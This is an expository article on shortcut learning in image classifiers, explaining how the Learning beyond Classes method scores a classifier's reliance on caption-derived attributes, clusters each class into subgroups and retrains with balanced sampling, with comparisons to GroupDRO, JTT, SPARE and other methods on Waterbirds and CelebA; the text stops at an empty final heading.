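# Relabelling training data by a classifier's reliance on attributes, with balanced sampling, to reduce shortcut learning

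## Why classifiers take shortcuts and how the damage is measured

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes. In shortcut learning, a common failure, the network bases its predictions on something that tends to accompany a class, such as the grass under a cow, instead of on the animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on ordinary benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. That alone allowed decent predictions, because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than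 others.

One family of methods is meant to repair such a classifier when nobody has identified the shortcut. These methods measure how strongly the trained classifier relies on each accompanying feature, split every class into parts according to that reliance, and retrain the classifier on the finer labels, sampling equally from each part. The central method is Learning beyond Classes (LBC), which Zheng, Ye and Zhang introduced in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024).

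### The Waterbirds example

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the problem is easy to see. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and the other 5% appears on the opposite one.

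An *attribute* is a describable feature of an input, such as a water background, that may or may not be part of what defines the class. The link between waterbirds and water backgrounds is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in much of the training data but is not essential to the class. It becomes a *shortcut* when a classifier uses it to make predictions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating spurious correlations as a property of the data and shortcuts as a property of the model. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given classifier never uses, and a repair method has to find the ones it does use.

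A *group* is the set of examples that share a true class and a true spurious attribute, and a *group label* is the human annotation that records this combination. Waterbirds has four groups, as does CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces used as the second example below.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
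| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Suppose a classifier labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird", regardless of the bird. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. Its average accuracy makes it look like a good bird classifier, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any group, is zero.

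Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the Waterbirds test set equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure. With every test image counted equally, the background rule would score only 50%. But when they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set, which raises the rule's score to 95%. Their averages therefore measure accuracy when the correlation still holds, and worst-group accuracy is needed to show what happens when it fails.

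Real networks can come close to the imaginary one. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after a single pass through the training images. After 300 passes, these had risen to 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the birds on the "wrong" background, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

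### Why ordinary training does not prevent this

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Given $N$ training images $x_n$ with class labels $y_n$, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier $f_\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)$$

The loss $\ell$ penalizes assigning low probability to the right class. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the sum. If a classifier that already uses the background learned to recognize all of them, its average accuracy would rise only from 95.0% to 96.2%. The objective also doesn't define a waterbird. As the survey points out, the network receives images and labels, and any rule that connects the two satisfies the objective.

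The network could in principle reach 100% accuracy using the bird itself, and the usual explanation for why it prefers the background is that the background is easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that a spurious feature dominates early training when it is both frequent and strong relative to the essential feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the same preference as a trade-off, in which a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the better fit to the data outweighs the added complexity. In their theory, more data can help by ruling out simple shortcuts, but under some conditions limiting the data protects against unreliable complex cues.

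A small artificial problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly what happens to the exceptions. Each example had one essential feature, one spurious feature on a scale four times as large, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the spurious feature to separate the majority of each class, then used the noise to memorize the minority examples one by one. Memorized noise does not help classify new examples, which is probably also why the Waterbirds network could reach 100% accuracy in training but only 60.0% on its worst test group.

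A held-out sample does not necessarily reveal the problem either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images. When they do, average accuracy stays high until deployment.

### CelebA, a less tidy case

In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. CelebA remains a standard benchmark alongside Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method that adds synthetic images to sparse parts of the training set, includes results on both.

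The correlation differs from the one in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond and 2% of the men, so "not blond" is the better guess for either gender. A classifier that used gender alone would do best to answer "not blond" every time, which would be right 85.1% of the time but miss every blond person. Gender can help only in combination with the hair's appearance, presumably by deciding doubtful cases. The damage is still no smaller than in Waterbirds. The fully trained ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

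CelebA's worst-group figures are also noisier. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so one image shifts that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In a second round of experiments with a wider search over training settings, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 1.9 on Waterbirds. A gap of two or three points on CelebA is therefore weak evidence by itself that one method is better than another.

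### What group labels make possible

If someone has labelled the groups, a simple remedy for much of the problem is to draw training images so that each group appears equally often. Half the birds over water are then landbirds, and the background no longer helps to predict the class.

Another option is to change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the group that currently fares worst:

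$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training proceeds, and scales each image's influence on the network by its group's weight. Equal sampling, by contrast, fixes the proportions of the groups in advance.

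GroupDRO gives little advantage over ERM once a large network fits every training image, because the loss is then near zero in all groups and the maximum is as small as the average. With standard settings, both methods reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. GroupDRO needed strong regularization, meaning a heavy penalty on large parameters or an early end to training, to keep the network from fitting every image. Regularization alone was not enough. With the heavy penalty, ERM fell to 21.3% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while GroupDRO reached 84.6%. After the wider search, Sagawa and colleagues obtained the following test accuracies.

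| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Most of the gain comes from balance alone, which lowers average accuracy by about two points. An even cruder form of balancing, discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest, also works. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reported good worst-group results from it on both datasets. Idrissi and colleagues later measured worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, against 87.1% and 86.9% for GroupDRO in the same experiments, but these differences are within the error bars. Balancing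 does not always help, though. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues got slightly lower worst-group accuracy with equal sampling than with ERM.

Group labels also help in choosing training settings and deciding when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues used labelled validation images this way, plain ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. They conclude that the labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. How poorly ERM does in a comparison therefore depends partly on how its settings were chosen.

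### Why group labels are usually missing

Both benchmarks have group labels for reasons that seldom apply elsewhere. The makers of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds, and CelebA came with annotations of many facial traits, including gender. For an ordinary dataset, someone would have to record the attribute for each image. Zheng and colleagues consider the expert knowledge and supervision this requires a significant barrier, and Delzer and Bender find that manual annotation is often infeasible.

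The cost of recording an attribute is perhaps a smaller difficulty than having to suspect it first. *NeuronTune* (2025) notes that training with group labels requires knowing the bias in advance and addresses only the bias that the labels specify. The labels don't have to specify it perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. But someone still had to choose an attribute close to the right one.

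In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The radiologist then added drain labels, which the test set had lacked, and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

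Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subsets automatically, by clustering the network's internal representations of the images in a class. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same technique barely separated the known subsets. These results suggest that clustering can substitute for the missing labels in some cases, but that its success depends heavily on the representations being clustered.

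### The procedure in outline

LBC clusters images by the classifier's reliance on attributes. It starts with an ERM classifier and a list of attributes that an image-captioning model detects in the training images. For each class and attribute, it computes a *spuriousness score* between 0 and 1 from the classifier's accuracy on class members with and without the attribute. Images in a class with similar scores for their detected attributes form a *subgroup*, and each image gets a *fine-grained label* that combines its class and subgroup. The classifier then trains on these labels, in batches that include small subgroups as often as large ones. LBC keeps repeating the scoring, clustering and training because a classifier that stops relying on one shortcut may start relying on another. It chooses which version to keep by validation accuracy, averaged over the detected attributes.

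## Scoring how much a classifier relies on each attribute

All the later steps of LBC build on its list of attributes and their spuriousness scores.

### From captions to attributes

Zheng and colleagues caption every training and validation image with ViT-GPT2, a 2022 model that joins an image encoder to the language model GPT-2. They use it without adapting it to the dataset. It produces one caption per image, of at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The text-processing program spaCy then extracts the nouns and adjectives, because these tend to name objects and visual patterns. From "a bird perched on top of a tree branch", it takes "bird", "top" and "tree branch". The researchers discard words that appear fewer than 10 times, because these cover too few images and may be captioning errors, and treat each remaining word as an attribute.

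This leaves 144 attributes for Waterbirds and 345 for CelebA, and the average image in either dataset has about 4.3 of them. Captioning took 9.7 minutes for Waterbirds and 4.6 hours for CelebA on one graphics processor (GPU), or roughly a tenth of a second per image. LBC captions each dataset only once, and the finished classifier predicts without captions.

The list includes backgrounds, objects, body parts and words such as "front" and "middle". It does not yet separate spurious attributes from those that define the class.

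### The formula

Take one class and one attribute, and divide the training images of that class into those whose captions contain the attribute and those whose captions don't. Let $p$ be the classifier's accuracy on the images with the attribute, $q$ its accuracy on the images without it, and $r = p/q$. The spuriousness score is

$$\gamma = \tanh\left(\left|\ln r\right|\right)$$

If the attribute makes no difference to accuracy, $r$ is 1, so its logarithm and the score are both 0. Taking the logarithm makes a doubling and a halving of accuracy count as equally large effects, the absolute value discards the direction, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) compresses the result into the range from 0 to 1.

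A simpler form makes the score easier to calculate by hand. By definition, $\tanh x = (e^{2x}-1)/(e^{2x}+1)$. With $x = |\ln r|$, the term $e^{2x}$ equals $r^2$ when $r$ is at least 1 and $1/r^2$ when it is smaller. Both cases lead to the same expression:

$$\gamma = \frac{|r^2-1|}{r^2+1} = \frac{|p^2-q^2|}{p^2+q^2}$$

In an invented example, a classifier gets 40% of landbirds right when the caption mentions a pool and 98% when it doesn't. The score for landbirds and "pool" is (0.960 − 0.160)/(0.960 + 0.160), or about 0.71. If accuracy is 99% when another attribute is present and 95% when it's absent, that attribute's score is only about 0.04. Because the formula uses a ratio, a ten-point gap gives a higher score when accuracy is low. Accuracies of 20% and 10% give 0.60, while 90% and 80% give 0.12.

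If every image of a class has the attribute, or none does, one of the two accuracies can't be calculated. Zheng and colleagues set the score to 0 in both cases and leave the attribute out. They reason that an attribute present in every image is probably the class object itself, and that an attribute present in none has no association with the class. The first assumption is open to doubt, because the method can't detect a shortcut without at least a few exceptions. If every training photograph of a waterbird showed water, a classifier could rely on water completely, yet water would score 0 for that class.

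### Why the direction of the effect does not count

On Waterbirds, the highest scores mostly go to attributes that hurt the classifier's accuracy. For landbirds, the ten highest-scoring attributes are "pool", "boat", "building", "pond", "surfboard", "sandy", "beach", "water", "body" and "frisbee". For waterbirds, they include "forest", "tree" and "branch". The classifier tends to mistake a landbird beside a pool for a waterbird, so its accuracy on landbirds is far lower when a pool is present than when it is absent.

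Incomplete captions probably explain much of this pattern. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier recognizes 99% of the 1,057 training waterbirds on water and 40% of the 56 on land, and that the captioner mentions each background in 60% of the images that show it. Most of the images captioned without the word "water" still show water, so accuracy on images without the word is 92% and the score for "water" is only 0.07. For a word that marks the rarer land backgrounds, accuracy is 40% with the word and 98% without it, so the same shortcut gives a score of 0.71.

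Without the absolute value, the 0.71 would become −0.71, and the most revealing attributes would rank last instead of first. They would still stand out when LBC clusters the images, so it is hard to predict from the formula alone how much keeping the sign would hurt accuracy. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues ran LBC with six versions of the score. These are the worst-group test accuracies, averaged over five runs.

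| Score computed from | Waterbirds, absolute value | Waterbirds, sign kept | CelebA, absolute value | CelebA, sign kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh of the log ratio | 87.3% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| log ratio | 82.9% | 85.1% | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| difference $p - q$ | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 78.8% |

The standard version does best on both datasets, beating the worst by 8.1 points on Waterbirds, but the results don't support a simple rule about which components help. Taking the absolute value helps with the tanh score and the plain difference but slightly hurts with the bare log ratio. The log ratio does better than the difference when both keep their signs, but worse when both are taken as absolute values. The comparison has no error bars. In the main experiments, the standard version's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA, so the spread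 of 3.1 points on CelebA could be partly chance.

The same team used the same score in a second method, SPUME, where its exact form mattered much less. SPUME trains a classifier on many small tasks, each of which uses images with one attribute for training and images with another for testing. The scores determine how often SPUME picks each attribute. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, report 85.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the standard score, 85.1% when every attribute had the same score, and 78.7% when tasks were built at random, without attributes. Nearly all of SPUME's gain over random tasks therefore came from having the attributes rather than from scoring them. LBC depends more on the scores because they determine each image's position when LBC forms subgroups.

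### What captions miss and misname

An attribute that never appears in a caption has no score, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Captions of 16 tokens leave out much of what an image contains, and general-purpose captioners are weakest on specialized details. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in the SPUME paper that such models may struggle when slight changes in an object's orientation or in geography matter. For size and orientation, LBC instead uses standard data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping the training images. That would not help with the hospital's metal token or the chest drain in the X-ray examples, which a captioner trained on everyday photographs would probably not mention.

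Changing the captioner made little difference on the benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues compared ViT-GPT2 with BLIP, which found about twice as many distinct attributes on CelebA but fewer per image. With SPUME, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.9% with ViT-GPT2 and 85.7% with BLIP. On CelebA, it was 84.4% with ViT-GPT2 and 86.0% with BLIP, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0. Both models can name ponds and forests, so this comparison can't show how well either would work on X-rays.

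Wrong names are less of a problem than missing ones, because a word is enough for scoring if it consistently picks out similar images. On CelebA, ViT-GPT2 sometimes reports a "christmas tree" where there is none. Zheng and colleagues found that images with this word had backgrounds in similar colours, such as red, and that images with the word "phone" showed people holding a hand close to the face. But wrong names could easily mislead someone who reads the list to learn what the classifier relies on. The evidence that odd words mark real patterns is also thin, since the paper shows only four images for each of two words.

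### When a high or low score misleads

Some high-scoring attributes describe the class itself. In NICO, a dataset of animals in varied settings, "bear" is among the ten highest-scoring attributes for bears. In ImageNet-9, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad classes, "cat" is on the list for cats and "bird" for birds. The rule that excludes attributes present in every image would remove these words if every caption named the animal. But a caption may omit "bear" when the bear is small, hidden or oddly posed, and the classifier may well fail on the same images. The score would then measure how visible the bear is, not how much the classifier relies on a shortcut.

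In a related case from CelebA, "blonde" is a top-ten attribute for people labelled *not* blond. The captioner described some of these people as blonde, contradicting their label. Many of them are presumably borderline cases, which would be hard to classify whichever attributes the classifier relied on.

A different problem is that rare attributes can score high by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of a class right whether or not a certain word is in the caption, so that the true score is 0. If ten images of the class have the word, there is a 7% chance that the classifier gets seven or fewer of them right, which produces a score of about 0.25 or higher. If only one image has the word and the classifier gets it wrong, the score is 1, the maximum. The threshold of 10 occurrences offers limited protection because it applies to the whole dataset, and a word that is common there can still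 be rare within one class. Ranking attributes by score also moves these chance results to the top, which may explain some of the stranger entries in the published lists, such as "frisbee" for landbirds.

Scores can also be too low because they use accuracy on the training images, almost all of which a large network can eventually classify correctly. If $p$ and $q$ are both at least 99%, the score cannot exceed about 0.01. For a network that fits every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' did on Waterbirds, every ratio would be 1 and every score 0, even if the network still relied on the background. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Shortly before that point, the scores would depend on the few images the network still misclassified and the words that happened to be in their captions.

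LBC's initial network for Waterbirds trained for 100 passes with random cropping and flipping, which makes exact memorization harder. Its top-ten lists contain recognizable backgrounds, which suggests that enough training errors remained for the scores to be useful. Training accuracy is worth checking before applying the method elsewhere. Computing the scores on held-out images would avoid the memorization problem, but the scores would be noisier because each attribute would have fewer images.

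An untrained classifier has no learned shortcuts to measure. When Zheng and colleagues started LBC from a randomly initialized network on ImageNet-9, it reached 46.4% validation accuracy, compared with 93.7% when they started from an ERM network trained from scratch. They attribute the low accuracy to noisy scores. But the random network also had to learn the nine classes during LBC training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

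### Testing reliance by changing the input

The score compares different images, and images with and without an attribute usually differ in other ways too. Even an accurate score may therefore reflect those other differences, and more data would not fix this. One can test whether the attribute itself matters by changing it in a given image and seeing whether the prediction changes.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) measures reliance by editing images, with a method called SPIRE. One of the paper's classifiers was tested on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. It detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket images with a person and 41.2% of those without. LBC's formula would turn these accuracies into a score of 0.63. SPIRE instead took images with both a racket and a person and covered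 the person with a grey box, without covering the racket. The classifier's racket prediction changed 63% of the time. The two numbers match by coincidence, because the first compares accuracies on separate sets of images and the second is a rate of changed predictions.

The accuracy gap could have causes other than the classifier's reliance on the player. Rackets photographed without a player might be smaller, partly hidden or lying in a cupboard, and any of these could make them harder to detect. Plumb and colleagues therefore prefer edited images, because the original and the copy differ only in the edit.

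Plumb and colleagues applied the test to about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs had almost no correlation in the data. For example, people appeared in 54% of all images and in 54% of images with a toothbrush, yet the classifier's toothbrush predictions depended on them. Conversely, when they built training sets with artificially strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the classifier largely ignored the correlation for five of the pairs. Counting how often objects occur together is therefore a poor guide to what a classifier uses. LBC's score has an advantage over such counts because it at least takes the classifier's errors into account.

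SPIRE provides stronger evidence than LBC, but unlike LBC it needs an outline or other location for each object. For a skin-lesion dataset without such outlines, Plumb and colleagues used a simple image-processing routine to find the coloured stickers that the classifier relied on, but someone had to know about the stickers first. The standard edit also works only for objects, not for a background such as a forest or a property such as "sandy". Finally, a grey box is unusual in an image, so the box itself may partly cause a changed prediction.

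More recent work on images has a similar trade-off. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) masked or suppressed regions of images from datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured the effect on classification. To choose the regions, they trained one additional network to predict the suspected attribute and another to predict the class from data balanced by that attribute. This method locates the evidence a classifier uses, but only for an attribute that someone has already named and labelled.

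Text is easier to edit, and the clearest comparison between observation and intervention comes from text classifiers. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their UNMASK pipeline uses a language model to propose surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and to write a small program that detects each one. The pipeline keeps patterns that occur often enough and whose association with a label recurs in held-out data. LBC's score has no comparable second check against chance associations.

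UNMASK next applies an observational screen, which has a similar purpose to LBC's score. The screen checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten selected patterns passed on both models. UNMASK then tests the patterns by intervention. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, a second checks the rewriting, and UNMASK measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. The intervention confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. If images behave similarly, many high LBC scores would reflect real reliance and a substantial minority would not, but ten patterns in text are not enough to estimate LBC's error rate precisely.

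The pattern with the strongest statistical association pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. It failed the test on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. But the test may have had too few examples, since the pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions. The reported average drop in probability was 7.4 points, about as large as for some confirmed patterns.

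UNMASK's results on film reviews are relevant to the problem of class words such as "bear". Words like "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 word patterns tested had a significant effect when the rewriting preserved the sentiment. The classifier evidently relied on the overall sentiment, as it should, rather than on individual words. LBC's score cannot make this distinction. The same test would be hard to apply to images, because removing the bear from a photograph also removes the reason for its label.

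Scores from interventions are also somewhat uncertain. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that when it removes several patterns at once, the measured drop overstates the contribution of each. They also checked 100 accepted rewritings by hand and found that six had changed which label was correct.

SPIRE and UNMASK can thus support the claim that a prediction depends on a specific object or pattern, to the extent that the edit is clean. A spuriousness score supports a weaker claim, that the classifier is more or less accurate on class members whose captions contain a certain word. That may be enough for LBC, which uses the scores to separate images that the classifier handles differently. A word can still separate them if it only accompanies the real cause of the errors, much as lipstick labels worked in place of gender labels when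 Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA.

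## Splitting each class into subgroups

LBC has to divide images, but each spuriousness score is for a pair of a class and an attribute. LBC therefore describes each image by the scores of the attributes in its caption.

### The spuriousness embedding

Zheng and colleagues call the description of an image its *spuriousness embedding*. It is a vector with one position for every attribute in the dataset, which makes 144 positions for Waterbirds. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the position for attribute $a$ holds

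$$\mathrm{SE}(x,y)_a = \begin{cases}\gamma(a,y) & \text{if the caption of } x \text{ contains } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma(a,y)$ is the spuriousness score of that attribute for that class. Since a caption usually yields only a few attributes, almost all positions are zero.

Here are invented scores for four attributes, followed by the vectors of three invented images.

| | pool | forest | branch | front |
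|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for landbirds | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Scores for waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Image 1: landbird, "a bird in front of a pool" | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Image 2: waterbird, "a bird on a branch in a forest" | 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Image 3: landbird, "a bird on a branch in a forest" | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

Images 2 and 3 have the same caption, but their vectors are 0.75 apart because a forest greatly affects the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds and hardly affects it on landbirds. Image 3's vector is only 0.04 from the origin, where every position is zero.

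If the vectors recorded only which words occur, images 2 and 3 would have the same vector, and a harmless word such as "top" would count as much as "forest". When Zheng and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, entering a 1 for every detected attribute, worst-group accuracy fell.

### From clusters to labels

LBC groups the vectors with k-means. The algorithm starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Zheng and colleagues use $K = 3$ on most datasets.

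They cluster the images of all classes together, so a single cluster can contain both landbirds and waterbirds. To keep the classes apart in the new labels, LBC reserves $K$ consecutive numbers for each class. The classes before class $y$ use up $(y-1)K$ numbers, so an image of class $y$ in cluster $p$ gets the fine-grained label

$$g = p + (y-1)K$$

With $K = 3$ and two classes, landbirds ($y = 1$) get labels 1 to 3 and waterbirds ($y = 2$) get labels 4 to 6. Suppose cluster 1 lies near the origin, cluster 2 around "pool" and cluster 3 around "forest". Image 1 then gets label 2, image 2 gets 3 + 3 = 6, and image 3 gets label 1.

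In this example, no landbird would fall into the forest cluster and no waterbird into the pool cluster, because each word scores too low for that class. Labels 3 and 5 would have no images, and LBC would skip them when sampling. Each class would have two subgroups instead of three.

A class with uniformly low scores might not split. On CelebA, Zheng and colleagues found that the initial network's scores were low on every attribute for non-blond people but high on some attributes for blond people. Most non-blond images would then lie near the origin and stay in one cluster. Clustering each class separately would always split such a class, even if the differences within it were trivial.

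### What lies near the origin

An image lies near the origin whenever its caption names no high-scoring attribute, whatever the image shows. The cluster there may therefore group images in which no such attribute was detected, rather than images that the classifier classifies in the same way.

In the earlier invented example, the captioner mentioned the background in 60% of images, "water" scored 0.07 for waterbirds, and the word for land scored 0.71. Nearly all waterbirds on water would lie near the origin, whether or not their captions mention water. About 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land would too, because their captions don't mention the land. LBC would label these 22 as ordinary waterbirds and give them no extra weight.

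Synonyms cause a milder problem. Zheng and colleagues describe a cluster as capturing a general attribute such as water, including ponds and rivers, but "pool" and "pond" occupy separate positions in the vectors, with nothing to mark them as related. If one landbird's caption contains "pool" and another's contains "pond", both scoring 0.71, the two images are 1.0 apart, and each is closer to the origin than to the other. They can still form one cluster, since each is only 0.50 from their midpoint. With ten such words, equally common and never in the same caption, each image would be 0.67 from the cluster's mean, barely less than its distance of 0.71 from the origin.

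Clustering also becomes less informative as the classifier improves. Zheng and colleagues note that an ideally robust classifier would give every image a vector of zeros. In practice, some scores would remain slightly above zero, and k-means would still split the images by these small scores, many of them due to chance. LBC repeats the clustering in every round of training, so its later splits may be less reliable than its first.

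### Other signals for dividing a class

A simpler way to form subgroups than using captions is to separate out the images that a network misclassifies early in training. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) stops training an ERM network before it fits every training image, collects the images it misclassifies, and trains a second network with those images repeated. JTT needs no captions and can pick up shortcuts that no caption mentions.

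On Waterbirds, the network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the error set. The published proportions imply that the set had roughly 257 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore mattered far more than the particular images, which suggests that a split can be useful without being exact.

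JTT depends heavily on when the first network stops. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and much shorter or longer training made the errors less informative. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason to look much earlier. They prove for a simplified two-layer network that, at the start of training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output for a class grows roughly in proportion to

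$$t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\lVert v_s\rVert$ is the strength of the feature, $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of images with the feature in this class and the other class, and $n$ is the size of the training set. In Waterbirds, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear on land backgrounds, so land pushes the output strongly towards "landbird". Water backgrounds appear with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, so water pushes the output towards "waterbird". The network should therefore give different outputs for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water well before it has fitted the birds on the less common background for their class.

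Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs within each class after one or two passes through the training data on the standard benchmarks. It sets the number of clusters by silhouette analysis, which measures how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the neighbouring one. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with GroupDRO on the subgroups from several methods, which helps to separate the effect of the split from the effect of the training method. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.2% with GEORGE, which clusters a fully trained network's representations, 83.5% with EIIL, which divides the data into two parts that the first network's rule fits differently, and 87.6% with SPARE. SPARE's result still used some group labels, because the researchers chose when to cluster by comparing the clusters with labelled validation images.

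*ExMap* (2024) clusters explanation heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. The clusters serve as substitute group labels for the validation images, and existing training methods then use those labels. Heatmaps might separate X-rays by a metal token that no captioner would mention, if the token occupies a particular place in the image.

None of these signals directly distinguishes an exception to a shortcut from an image that is hard for a legitimate reason, such as a half-hidden bear. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) addresses this with a method called GIC, which uses a second dataset with a slightly different mix of groups. Two groups might make up 10% and 90% of the training data but 20% and 80% of the comparison data. GIC trains a model to predict the spurious attribute. One part of its objective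 rewards predictions that correlate with the class in the training data, and another rewards a difference in that correlation between the datasets. A feature that defines the class should correlate with the class equally in both datasets, so the second part discourages GIC from relying on it. However, GIC needs a comparison dataset in which the shortcut is weaker, which is difficult to find when the shortcut is unknown.

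### A blur test on the finished classifier

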